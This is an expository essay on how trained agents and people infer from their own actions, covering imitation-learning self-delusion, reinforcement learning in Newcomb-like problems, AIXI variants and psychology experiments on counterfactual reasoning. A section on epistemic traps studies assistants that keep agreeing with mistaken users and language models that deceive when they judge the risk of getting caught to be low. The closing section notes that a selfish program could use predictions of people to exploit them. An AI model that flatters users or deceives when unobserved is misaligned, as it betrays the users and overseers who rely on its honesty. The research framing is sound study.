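A system trained on examples or rewards ends up choosing as if it supposed its actions in a particular way, even though its engineers wrote no rule for supposition into it. What the system infers from its own actions can show which way that is. A system that conditionalises treats an action as evidence about whatever usually causes actions of that kind, while one that treats the action as an intervention learns only from the results.

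### Mistaking one's own choice for an expert's

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that learns to imitate an expert. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

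When the model has to choose for itself, it gives each box a probability of 0.5, because the expert opened each box half the time. It picks box 1 at random. If it then conditionalises on this choice, it concludes that

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

A model that picks box 1 and becomes certain the prize is there would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion. The true chance that the prize is in the chosen box is 0.5, and the model gets this right if it treats its choice as an intervention, which removes the causal arrow from the prize's location to the choice. The error doesn't arise if the model can see where the prize is, because its choice then gives it no further information.

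Experience may not correct the error. Ortega and colleagues also had a model imitate an expert who plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. When the model conditionalises on picking a machine, the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any other, rise by a factor of 6. If it then loses, the odds fall only by a factor of 3. So after one pick and one loss, the machine's probability of being the best rises from 0.2 to 0.33. If the model instead treats its pick as an intervention, that probability falls to 0.08.

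In one run of 20 rounds, the conditionalising model picked the same wrong machine 19 times, although it won only 5 rounds. It settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues report. The intervening model was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each run.

A language model faces the same problem because each piece of text it generates becomes part of the context for the next. Suppose a model trained on doctors' letters writes that a patient's scan was clear. When a doctor writes this, it is good evidence that someone looked at the scan. The model may continue the letter as if someone had, even though the sentence came only from the model. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the context is informative. They also warn that retraining a model on its own output would confirm its mistakes.

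Their remedy is to let the model act and then have the expert show what he would have done at that point. Training rewards the model for giving the expert's action a high probability. The expert must be available during training, because recordings don't show how he would have continued after a choice he didn't make.

The model goes wrong in this example because it conditionalises using probabilities that describe someone else, so the example does not count against evidential decision theory. If its probabilities reflected that it had picked at random, its choice would be independent of the prize's location, and conditionalising would leave the probability at 0.5.

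A model generating a series of actions implicitly predicts who will choose the later ones, and a wrong prediction can mislead it in the same way as the expert's hidden knowledge. A paper listed by the research programme MATS calls this problem predictor-policy incoherence. For example, a model trained on strong players' chess games might sacrifice a piece because strong players who do so usually go on to win, even though it can't play the moves that would justify the sacrifice.

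### Rewards that depend on the policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives. A value-based agent estimates the reward from each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate more and more often. The standard theory assumes that rewards depend on the action taken and not on the agent's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it takes each action.

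Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, drop this assumption. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. The expected rewards are

- from taking one box: 10p
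- from taking both boxes: 10p + 5
- from the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to always take one box, which gives a reward of 10. But whatever p is, the agent finds that taking both boxes gives 5 more than taking one, so it takes both more often. This lowers p, which reduces the reward for either action, and the agent ends up with 5.

Bell and colleagues study value-based agents whose estimates become accurate and who come to choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, meaning that every action it takes is among the best available given that policy. The agent compares its actions while holding its policy fixed, much as a causal decision theorist holds the prediction fixed.

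Like the boundedly rational inductive agents described earlier, a value-based agent can learn to take one box if the predictor foresees both its usual and its random actions. In Bell and colleagues' version, an agent can also settle on one-boxing if it stops exploring before it learns that taking both boxes gives more reward. So a tester can't conclude that a trained agent reasons evidentially just because it takes one box.

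Bell and colleagues think such environments are common, and give the example of a self-driving car. Suppose a company tests careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days, and other drivers don't know which style the car is using. Careful driving may do well in the test. But once drivers learn that the car is always careful, they may cut in front of it more often, so the test overestimates how well the careful policy will work.

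A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards vary continuously with the policy, but an agent may never reach one. In the Death in Damascus problem, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which is also the best policy. An agent that takes whichever action currently looks best, apart from rare random trials, never gives the two cities equal probability, so its policy never settles.

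Agents whose action probabilities change smoothly with their estimates can do better. In one variant, meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, and the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Simulated agents reliably learned this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which even these agents almost surely never settle on a policy.

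A designer can avoid the loss in Newcomb's problem by having the agent compare whole policies instead of actions. In the version where a policy's value is 5 + 5p, the agent would then choose p = 1. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements agents for simple problems of this kind. These agents keep a set of hypotheses about the environment and plan to maximise the lowest expected reward across that set.

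When an overseer assigns the rewards, the agent's choices also depend on how the overseer supposes that an action was taken. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximise a score based on the overseer's estimate of how good an action was. If the overseer in Newcomb's problem sees only which boxes the agent took, and calculates the expected winnings by conditionalising on that, one-boxing scores higher when the predictor is reliable. The agent therefore takes one box, even if it is a causal reasoner.

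### Universal agents

AIXI, an idealised agent Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, gives some probability to every environment a program could simulate, and more to those with shorter programs. It then chooses actions to maximise expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, but it shows what an agent with unlimited computing power would infer from its own actions.

AIXI's hypotheses describe how the environment responds to actions, not where the actions come from. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. It weights each hypothesis by

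prior probability × probability of the observations and rewards, given the actions.

AIXI's formula doesn't include the probability of its actions, so AIXI treats them as interventions. This protects AIXI from self-delusion, but it can't represent itself as a program running inside the world it predicts.

Wyeth and Hutter study a direct remedy called joint AIXI, which predicts its actions along with everything else. It weights each hypothesis by

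prior probability × probability of the actions, observations and rewards together,

including the action it is considering. Hypotheses that made this action likely gain weight, so Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI as following a kind of evidential decision theory.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn even a trivial environment. Suppose each action is 0 or 1, and the reward always equals the action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's confidence that the next reward will match keeps falling short of certainty, although every earlier reward matched. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards shrinks towards 0. But the proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would choose such a sequence itself. The problem disappears in deterministic environments if joint AIXI rescales its predictions at each step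 so that they add up to 1, which the standard version doesn't do.

An agent can predict its own actions without being evidential. Self-AIXI, another variant, is uncertain about both its policy and its environment, but its prior treats the two as independent, so it can't learn about the environment by learning about its policy. The probabilities of its actions cancel out of the calculation, and it predicts the results of its actions much as AIXI does.

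*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops the independence assumption. Each agent considers hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself. Other agents may resemble it because developers built them from the same base model, or because they found the same solution to a similar task. Describing two copies of one agent takes a shorter program than describing two unrelated agents, so a prior that favours short programs also favours universes with similar agents. The paper proves that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

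In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose an agent gives probability s to the other player being its exact copy, and otherwise expects him to cooperate half the time. Suppose also that its own action is no evidence about whether he is a copy. The agent's probability that he cooperates is then s + (1 − s)/2 conditional on its own cooperation, and (1 − s)/2 conditional on its own defection. These differ by s, so with the payoffs used earlier, the agent cooperates when s is at least 1/2.

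The paper presents this as the rational way for an agent to reason when it is part of the world it predicts. The proof supports only the prediction that similar agents will act alike, and a causal decision theorist can accept that prediction and still defect.

The paper also proves that its agents come close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, if the true universe is among their hypotheses. These beliefs can still be wrong about actions that an agent never takes. For example, an agent that always cooperates gets no evidence about what would happen if it defected.

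### False beliefs about untried actions

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a false belief of this kind can sustain itself. An assistant wants the approval of a user who is mistaken, and it can either agree with him or correct him. Its model of users has only one parameter, θ. It assumes that users approve of agreement with probability θ and of correction with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent users who usually like both.

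Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 80% of the time. The assistant would win approval more often by correcting them, but what it learns depends on whether it agrees with them or corrects them.

| | If it always agrees | If it always corrects |
|---|---|---|
| **Best-fitting value of θ** | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Expected approval for agreeing** | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Expected approval for correcting** | 0.4 | 0.8 |
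| **What it does next** | Agrees | Corrects |

Both habits are stable. An assistant that always agrees correctly predicts how much users approve of agreement, but it underestimates by half how much they would approve of being corrected. Because it never corrects anyone, it never sees evidence against this estimate.

Occasional experiments wouldn't help this assistant. If it corrected users 10% of the time, the best-fitting θ would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, and agreeing would still look better. It would have to correct them more than 25% of the time before correcting looked better. An assistant that estimated the two approval rates separately would need only enough experiments to estimate the approval rate for corrections well.

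If users approve of each response less than half the time, the assistant keeps switching between them. Suppose they approve of agreement 30% of the time and of correction 40%. After a period of agreeing, the assistant expects correction to succeed 70% of the time and switches. After a period of correcting, it expects agreement to succeed 60% of the time and switches back. In Xu and colleagues' model, correction is the only lasting behaviour when users approve of it more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time.

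An agent can also keep a false belief when its model could represent the truth. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, the payoff is 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception, and -100 for getting caught. Deception has the higher expected payoff if the chance of getting caught is below 0.45. Suppose the true chance is 0.2 but the agent believes it is 0.5. The agent then expects a payoff of 0 from deceiving and stays honest, so it never learns that deception would yield 60 on average. A designer would welcome this mistake, but the agent's honesty depends on it never testing the belief.

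### What tests of language models can show

Language models give fluent answers to questions about what would happen if they acted differently. Giving good answers, predicting their own behaviour accurately, and using those predictions to choose actions need separate tests, because a model may do one without doing the next.

| Ability | Possible test | What could mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
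| **Reasoning about counterfactuals in words** | Ask what each choice in Newcomb's problem would lead to | The model may be repeating arguments from its training text |
| **Predicting its own behaviour** | Ask what it would choose, then offer it the choice in a separate conversation | The model may always predict its most common choice |
| **Choosing on the basis of a belief** | Change the belief and see whether the choice changes | The change may also act as an instruction |

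One can test whether a model is repeating a familiar answer by changing the numbers in the problem. If the transparent box in Newcomb's problem holds $400,000 instead of $1,000, conditionalising favours taking one box only when the predictor's accuracy is above 70%, rather than just over 50%. A model that recommends taking one box at 60% accuracy in both versions isn't working out the expected values by conditionalising, even if it explains evidential decision theory well.

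A model's accuracy at predicting its own choices should be compared with a baseline. If a model takes both boxes in 95% of conversations, it can reach 95% accuracy by always predicting that it will take both. A better test uses questions on which the model's choices vary, and checks whether the model predicts them better than a second model that has seen a record of the first model's past choices.

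Xu and colleagues tested whether changing a belief changes a choice. They gave six language models the choice between honesty and deception described above, at 11 different probabilities of getting caught. The models included GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each run had 50 rounds, and the model could see what had happened in the last 10. A prompt set what the model should believe about the risk.

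Models prompted to be overconfident deceived almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught, while models prompted to be pessimistic almost never deceived, even when there was no risk. Under a third prompt, which allowed a wide range of beliefs, models deceived less often as the risk rose, though many still deceived when honesty had the higher reward. The prompts clearly changed the models' behaviour, but a model that is told the risk is negligible and keeps deceiving after being caught repeatedly may be following the prompt rather than acting on a belief.

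Xu and colleagues also tested the approval model by varying how often agreeing and correcting earned a reward. As their theory predicts, the models switched between the two most often when neither was likely to earn one. However, a model that repeated an action after a success and switched after a failure would show the same pattern, without any belief about the action it wasn't taking.

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models' actions matched beliefs supplied to them. The models played Werewolf, a game in which three of nine players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. The beliefs were estimates of each player's role, which a separate program made from the events of the game. In 200 paired comparisons, the side opposing the werewolves won 20.5% of games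 without these estimates and 39% with them. Yet the models' actions directly matched the estimates only about 21% of the time.

Gao and colleagues leave open whether the models won more because they used the estimates. Giving the estimates only to the werewolves helped their opponents more than giving them only to the opponents did, which counts against that explanation. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, since a player may have good reason to bluff or may have noticed something in the conversation that the program missed.

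*EpiAgent* (2026) instead trains a language model to form beliefs and act on them. The model first guesses the other player's private information, such as a hidden card, then chooses an action based on that guess. Training rewards it when the guess helps predict what it observes next. In a bargaining game and a simple form of poker, it outperformed models that were only prompted to reason, as well as a model trained by reinforcement learning without a separate belief stage. The researchers also intervened on the model's beliefs and found that these beliefs contributed to its choice of action. This is better evidence that beliefs guide choices than a correlation between them, which could have a common cause.

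The beliefs in Werewolf and in *EpiAgent* are about other players, so a model could use them well and still be unable to predict itself. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test in which rewards depend on self-prediction. Its environments can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. For example, an environment might reward an action only if the agent would also have taken it after seeing something different. An agent might do well in one such environment by learning a fixed habit, so the test averages its performance across many of them.

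## Matching human reasoning and the obstacles to it

Psychologists study how people reason about a choice by changing what someone knows and seeing whether she chooses differently. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported such an experiment with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In some games, they told players what the other player had chosen.

| What the player knew | Share who cooperated |
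|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's choice | 37% |

Savage's sure-thing principle implies that if a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma would defect whichever choice she knew the other player had made, she should also defect when she doesn't know that choice. Many experimental participants violated this principle by cooperating only when they didn't know. Psychologists call this the disjunction effect, and Croson (1999) and Li and Taplin (2002), among others, have since studied it.

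### Why people cooperate when they don't know

Shafir and Tversky argue that people who are uncertain often fail to think through each possibility, so they don't notice that defecting is better whether the other player cooperates or defects. Shafir and Tversky interpret choices in Newcomb's problem the same way.

Evidential reasoning would produce the same pattern even in people who think the problem through. According to Dhami and al-Nowaihi's *Evidential equilibria* (2013), people who are uncertain about others' actions often treat their own as evidence of what others will do. A player who conditionalises on her own choice may cooperate because she takes cooperating as a sign that the other player is cooperating too. Once she knows what he did, her choice is no longer evidence about his, so she defects.

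Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025) argue in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability* that the effect is consistent with the law, even though the law seems to require the 37% to lie between 3% and 16%. Among players who aren't told what their opponents did, the overall cooperation rate must lie between the rate for those whose opponents in fact cooperated and the rate for those whose opponents defected. But the 3% and 16% come from players who were told. Telling a player what her opponent did changes her situation, and the law doesn't determine how often she will cooperate after that.

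### Cooperation as a response to being seen through

Valerio Capraro and Joseph Halpern explain human cooperation by treating people as translucent players, who think that others may detect an intention to defect. Suppose Player 1 gives probability p to Player 2 cooperating, and thinks that if she switched to defecting, he would detect it with probability e and defect too. With the payoffs used throughout, she expects

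- from cooperating: 2p
- from defecting: p × (e × 1 + (1 − e) × 3) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 + 2p(1 − e).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when e × p is at least 1/2. If she already knows what he has chosen, he can no longer respond to her intentions, so she should defect. Translucency is therefore also consistent with the disjunction effect.

The model also fits the effect of payoffs. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared four games that differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation. As this payoff rose, cooperation rose from 23% to 60%. In the model, a player with p = 0.8 cooperates only if e is at least 0.625 when mutual cooperation pays 2, but only 0.375 when it pays 2.5. If people differ in how transparent they think they are, more of them will cooperate at the higher payoff.

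The beliefs the account requires are harder to defend. Charness and colleagues also found that participants' expectations about cooperation closely tracked the actual rates. But since e can't exceed 1, a translucent player with our payoffs cooperates only if p is at least 1/2. In a population where only 23% cooperate, the cooperators would have to be far more optimistic than the average participant.

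Players would also have to think detection likely, even where it is impossible. Pighin, Byrne and Tentori, in *"If Only" Counterfactual Thoughts about Cooperative and Uncooperative Decisions in Social Dilemmas*, had students play for chocolates, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in place of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each student believed that the other player was in another laboratory and could not communicate with her, yet 58% cooperated. A student who expected 58% of others to cooperate, and cared only about her own chocolates, would have needed to put the chance of detection at 68% or more.

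A defender of translucency can reply that people carry over habits from everyday life, where their intentions often show. That is plausible, but then translucency explains how people acquired the habit of cooperating rather than what they believe about their current opponent.

Other motives predict much of the same behaviour. Some of the 16% who cooperated after learning that the other player had cooperated may have wanted to return the favour, which translucency doesn't explain. Adding a case in which the other player has already made a secret choice could separate the explanations further.

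| Why a player might cooperate | Knows he defected | Knows he cooperated | Doesn't know, and he is still choosing | Doesn't know, but he has already chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She doesn't think through both possibilities** | Defects | Defects | May cooperate | May cooperate |
| **She treats her choice as evidence of his** | Defects | Defects | May cooperate | May cooperate |
| **She thinks he may detect her intention** | Defects | Defects | May cooperate | Defects |
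| **She wants to repay cooperation** | Defects | May cooperate | May cooperate | May cooperate |

People also depart from the models when none of these motives should matter. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer. They knew it would cooperate until they defected once and then defect for good, so they only had to work out whether the immediate gain from defecting was worth the later loss. Only 1–3% always chose as rational choice theory predicts, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time.

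### Which alternatives people think of

After the students in Pighin and colleagues' experiment had chosen, the computer told them what the other player had done, though there was no other player. Those who had cooperated learned that he had defected, which left them with nothing, and those who had defected learned that he had cooperated, which gave them 5 chocolates. The experimenters then asked how things could have been better, or worse, and told them to begin the answer with "if only", which works for both in Italian, the language of the experiment. Another group read a story about someone who played the game with the same results, and answered the same question about her.

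Pighin and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other games. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is best for both players, but a player who cooperates alone earns nothing. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome, and each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad outcome: players who changed something outside their control** | 71% | 73% | 76% |
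| **Bad outcome: readers who changed the protagonist's own choice** | 92% | 68% | 66% |
| **Good outcome: players who changed something outside their control** | 85% | 75% | 66% |
| **Good outcome: readers who changed something outside the protagonist's control** | 49% | 60% | 72% |

The players nearly always changed the other player's decision. Readers mostly changed the protagonist's own choice after a bad outcome, but not after a good one.

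The payoffs alone don't seem to explain the players' answers. The other player's choice made the bigger difference in all three games. For example, a lone cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have won 1 chocolate by defecting, but 3 if the other player had cooperated. But the readers, who saw the same payoffs, answered differently after bad outcomes, even in a follow-up in which they received as many chocolates as the protagonist.

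Pighin and colleagues also argue that the players were not merely avoiding blame, because in earlier experiments people who watched someone else attempt a task gave the same kind of answers as the person attempting it. They suggest that players may picture the situation differently because they know why they made their choices.

The players gave these answers after choosing, so the answers don't show what they considered while deciding. But such thoughts may affect their next decision. A player who thinks "if only he had cooperated" may lower her estimate of how often people cooperate, which is p in Capraro and Halpern's account.

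People's sense of what is normal also affects which alternatives they think of. In a story by Daniel Kahneman and Tversky, a man dies in a car accident while driving home by a route he rarely takes. Readers tend to think "if only he had taken his regular route". They think this less often if he had a good reason for the detour, such as collecting medicine for his sick wife.

Dixon and Byrne, in *'If only' counterfactuals about exceptional actions*, tested whether people prefer the normal action even when another unusual action would have turned out better. In their story, Peter usually bets €10 at cards, but this time he considers €20 and then bets €30. A larger bet attracts fewer opponents. When he lost, 50% of participants changed his bet to the usual €10 and 20% changed it to €20. When he won, 19% chose €10 and 53% chose €20, which might have won him more.

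Dixon and Byrne conclude that people imagine changing an unusual action back to the normal one unless another unusual action might have done better. But hindsight alone could explain both results. When Peter lost, he would have lost least by betting €10, and when he won, only the €20 bet could have increased his winnings. Dixon and Byrne reject this explanation for the first result because few participants had judged €10 to be the best bet, but the participants judged this before they knew who had the better cards.

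They also found that an earlier question could change the answers. When participants had first explained what Peter's best decision would be, only 37% changed his bet after he lost. The rest changed something else, such as his luck or his cards.

A modeller needs a separate rule for which suppositions come to mind, because a selection function doesn't determine this. Jonathan Phillips and colleagues propose that people sample possible actions, favouring those that seem likely and valuable. A model could choose a short list of actions this way, then evaluate each one with a selection function. This keeps the agent from treating an unusual action's results as unlikely merely because the action is unusual.

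The remaining difficulty is that people's sense of what is normal may also affect which states they count as closest. In the comic strip about jumping off a bridge, the father and son consider the same supposition but hold different things fixed. A modeller has to find out what each considers normal to predict their answers, but should use a causal model to work out what would really happen.

### Conclusions people do not draw

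*Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners* (Solaki, 2021) collects evidence against logical omniscience, the assumption that agents believe every consequence of their beliefs. In a test by Peter Wason, participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

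The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose A alone or A and 4, and fewer than 10% got the original version right. People do much better with a familiar rule, such as having to be over 18 to drink alcohol.

Whether people accept an inference also depends on its kind. In an experiment by Marcus and Rips that Solaki cites, people accepted the step from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q" 98% of the time, but the step from "if p, then q" and "not q" to "not p" only 52% of the time.

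People can depart from classical logic without making a mistake. When people are told about a student that "if she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library" and "she has an essay to write", they conclude that she will study late in the library. Many withdraw this conclusion if they also hear "if the library stays open, she will study late in the library". Solaki lists this among the failures to draw valid inferences, but the extra sentence may make people wonder whether the library will be open. Conditional belief can represent this, since an agent can believe that the student will study late given that she has an essay, without believing it given that she has an essay and the library is closed.

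To represent people's failure to draw some conclusions, a modeller can add impossible worlds, states where the laws of logic don't hold. Someone who believes "if p, then q" and "p" but hasn't put them together considers it possible that both are true and q isn't. But if the modeller allows all such states, the agent may fail to draw even the most obvious conclusions. Solaki therefore represents each step of reasoning explicitly and specifies how much mental effort it takes, so the agent draws only the conclusions within its capacity.

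Suppose it takes 1 unit of effort to see that the A matters and 2 to see that the 7 does. A person with 2 units who starts with the A has only 1 left, which isn't enough to see that the 7 matters. This explains why some people choose the A alone. It doesn't explain why others also choose the 4, which is a wrong inference rather than a missing one, so the modeller would also have to give the agent a faulty inference rule. To explain why people do better with the drinking rule, the effort needed would have to depend on what the rule is about.

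Impossible worlds could also help model programs that can prove facts about themselves, since such a world can represent a program giving an output that it doesn't actually give. The modeller would still have to decide which impossible world is closest, and so would face Soares and Fallenstein's question about which other mathematical facts would change along with the output.

People can also be wrong about their own beliefs and choices. Solaki cites experiments by Johansson and colleagues in which people didn't notice that they had been given an option they hadn't chosen, and then gave reasons for choosing it. Epistemic models that make agents certain of their own actions leave out such errors.

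### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

In the three-move game, Player 1 has to consider what Player 2 would believe about her last move. Psychologists test a simpler form of this ability with the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks a child where Sally believes the marble is. Children under four generally answer "in the box".

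Bolander, in *Seeing is Believing*, works out the right answer in dynamic epistemic logic. At first there is one state, in which the marble is in the basket. The event model for Anne's move contains two events, "the marble moves to the box" and "nothing happens". The marble does move, and Anne considers only that possible, while Sally considers only "nothing happens" possible. Combining the state with the two events gives this model:

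| State | Where the marble is | States Anne considers possible | States Sally considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| α (actual) | Box | α only | β only |
| β | Basket | β only | β only |

At α, Sally believes that the marble is in the basket, as she should. But Bolander points out that the result would be the same if she had never left the room, because the event model specifies that she doesn't see the move. He therefore lets what an agent considers possible depend on whether she is watching, so the same event model works whether or not Sally is present. With ten agents, a standard event model would need 513 events to cover every combination of watchers, while his needs two.

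Bolander wants to give robots a method that works at any depth of belief about belief. People have more trouble as the depth increases. Between the ages of about five and nine, children learn to handle beliefs about beliefs about the facts. Some adults can handle four levels, but van Eijck and Verbrugge (workshop proceedings *Reasoning About Other Minds*, 2011) observe that many people seem to lose track after only a few.

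A modeller can represent this by limiting how many levels an agent considers. In a game that Halpern and Pass describe, each player announces a number and the higher number earns a bonus. Each level of reasoning about rationality excludes one more number, so if the numbers run from 1 to 10, a player needs nine levels to conclude that both players will announce 10. If she stops after two, she excludes only 1 and 2.

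A depth limit doesn't specify what a person assumes when she reaches it. Bolander discusses an agent that assumes everyone else believes whatever it believes. Such an agent fails the Sally-Anne task because it knows the marble is in the box and so thinks Sally believes this too. In the three-move game, a Player 1 who reasons this way knows she would take the 3 at the end and assumes Player 2 expects this. She therefore continues, but if Player 2 doubts her judgement, he stops and she gets 1 instead of 2.

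An agent can pass the test without understanding another person's beliefs. Bolander notes that it could give the right answer because it wrongly believes the marble is still in the basket. The tester should therefore also ask where the marble really is.

### Reasoning from another person's position

People often use "if I were you" to predict what others will do or to advise them. Philosophers call such a conditional a counteridentical. It is hard to represent with a selection function because a model normally has no state in which one player is another. It is also ambiguous, since the speaker may keep some of her own characteristics when she imagines being someone else. Bringsjord, Ghosh and Payne-Joyce report in *Deontic Counteridenticals and the Design of Ethically Correct Intelligent Agents* that the psychologist Paul Meehl asked which characteristics should count.

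The example of the two people choosing between cafés shows why this matters. Player 2 gets 3 if they meet at the first café and 2 if they meet at the second, and Player 1's payoffs are reversed. Suppose Player 1 has decided on the second café, but Player 2 thinks Player 1 is equally likely to go to either.

| What Player 1 keeps when she imagines being Player 2 | Value of the first café | Value of the second café | Conclusion |
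|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither her knowledge nor her preferences** | 1.5 | 1 | "I would go to the first" |
| **Her knowledge of where she is going** | 0 | 2 | "I would go to the second" |
| **Her preferences** | 1 | 1.5 | "I would go to the second" |

To predict what another person will do, a reasoner should adopt both his beliefs and his preferences. To advise him, she should use her own knowledge but his preferences. If she uses her own preferences, she works out only what she would like in his place. A modeller can therefore represent "if I were you" as a decision problem that combines parts of two people's beliefs and preferences, without needing a state in which they are the same person.

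This is harder when the speaker imagines having someone else's tastes, because she then has to compare how much two people value something. Economists make such comparisons when they weigh one person's gain against another's loss. According to Bringsjord and colleagues, Matthew Adler showed how much some of this work relies on counteridenticals, but he thought they were too difficult to formalise and proposed an approach that avoids them.

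Bringsjord and colleagues want to formalise "if I were you" conditionals so that robots can learn duties from one another. A robot that sees a well-behaved robot refrain from an action would reason, "If I were that robot, I would be obligated to refrain", and would then refrain too. They hope this will be faster than programming each duty in formal logic. But a duty can depend on a robot's role. If a cleaning robot sees a security robot refuse to leave a door, it shouldn't conclude that it must also stay there. The observing robot needs to know which of the other robot's characteristics create the duty, which is again Meehl's question.

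### Whether to copy people or only predict them

Bolander distinguishes two reasons to formalise a false-belief task: to model human reasoning and to give an autonomous agent a way to reason. A designer might want the agent to reason about people without reasoning like them.

Many human patterns of reasoning are mistakes, which is a reason for a robot to predict them without copying them. A robot that fails to see why the 7 card matters in the Wason selection task will miss violations of a rule, and one that assumes others share its beliefs will misjudge what someone who has been out of the room believes. But the robot still has to expect such mistakes from the people it deals with.

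Suppose a program plays our Prisoner's Dilemma against people who cooperate at the rates Shafir and Tversky found. If it announces that it will cooperate, only 16% of people will cooperate, and its expected payoff is 0.32. If it cooperates without announcing this, 37% will cooperate, and its expected payoff is 0.74. The program could predict these rates without sharing the disjunction effect. A designer who assumed that people generally repay cooperation might mistakenly have the program make the announcement. A selfish program could use the same data to choose to say nothing and defect, for an expected payoff of 1.74, so accurate prediction can also be used against people.

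The argument for copying human reasoning starts from limits that machines share. Solaki argues that standards of rationality should be attainable by the reasoners they apply to. Neither a person nor a robot with one second to act can follow a rule that requires drawing every consequence of its beliefs. Both may use limited time well by considering only a few likely and valuable actions, or by stopping after a few levels of belief about belief.

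This argument supports copying the general method of human reasoning but not its specific limits. A computer may follow ten levels of nested belief, which a person can't, but have too little time to compare millions of possible plans. Its designer should set its limits according to what it can do and how much harm a mistake would do. When the computer predicts a person, it should use that person's limits instead.
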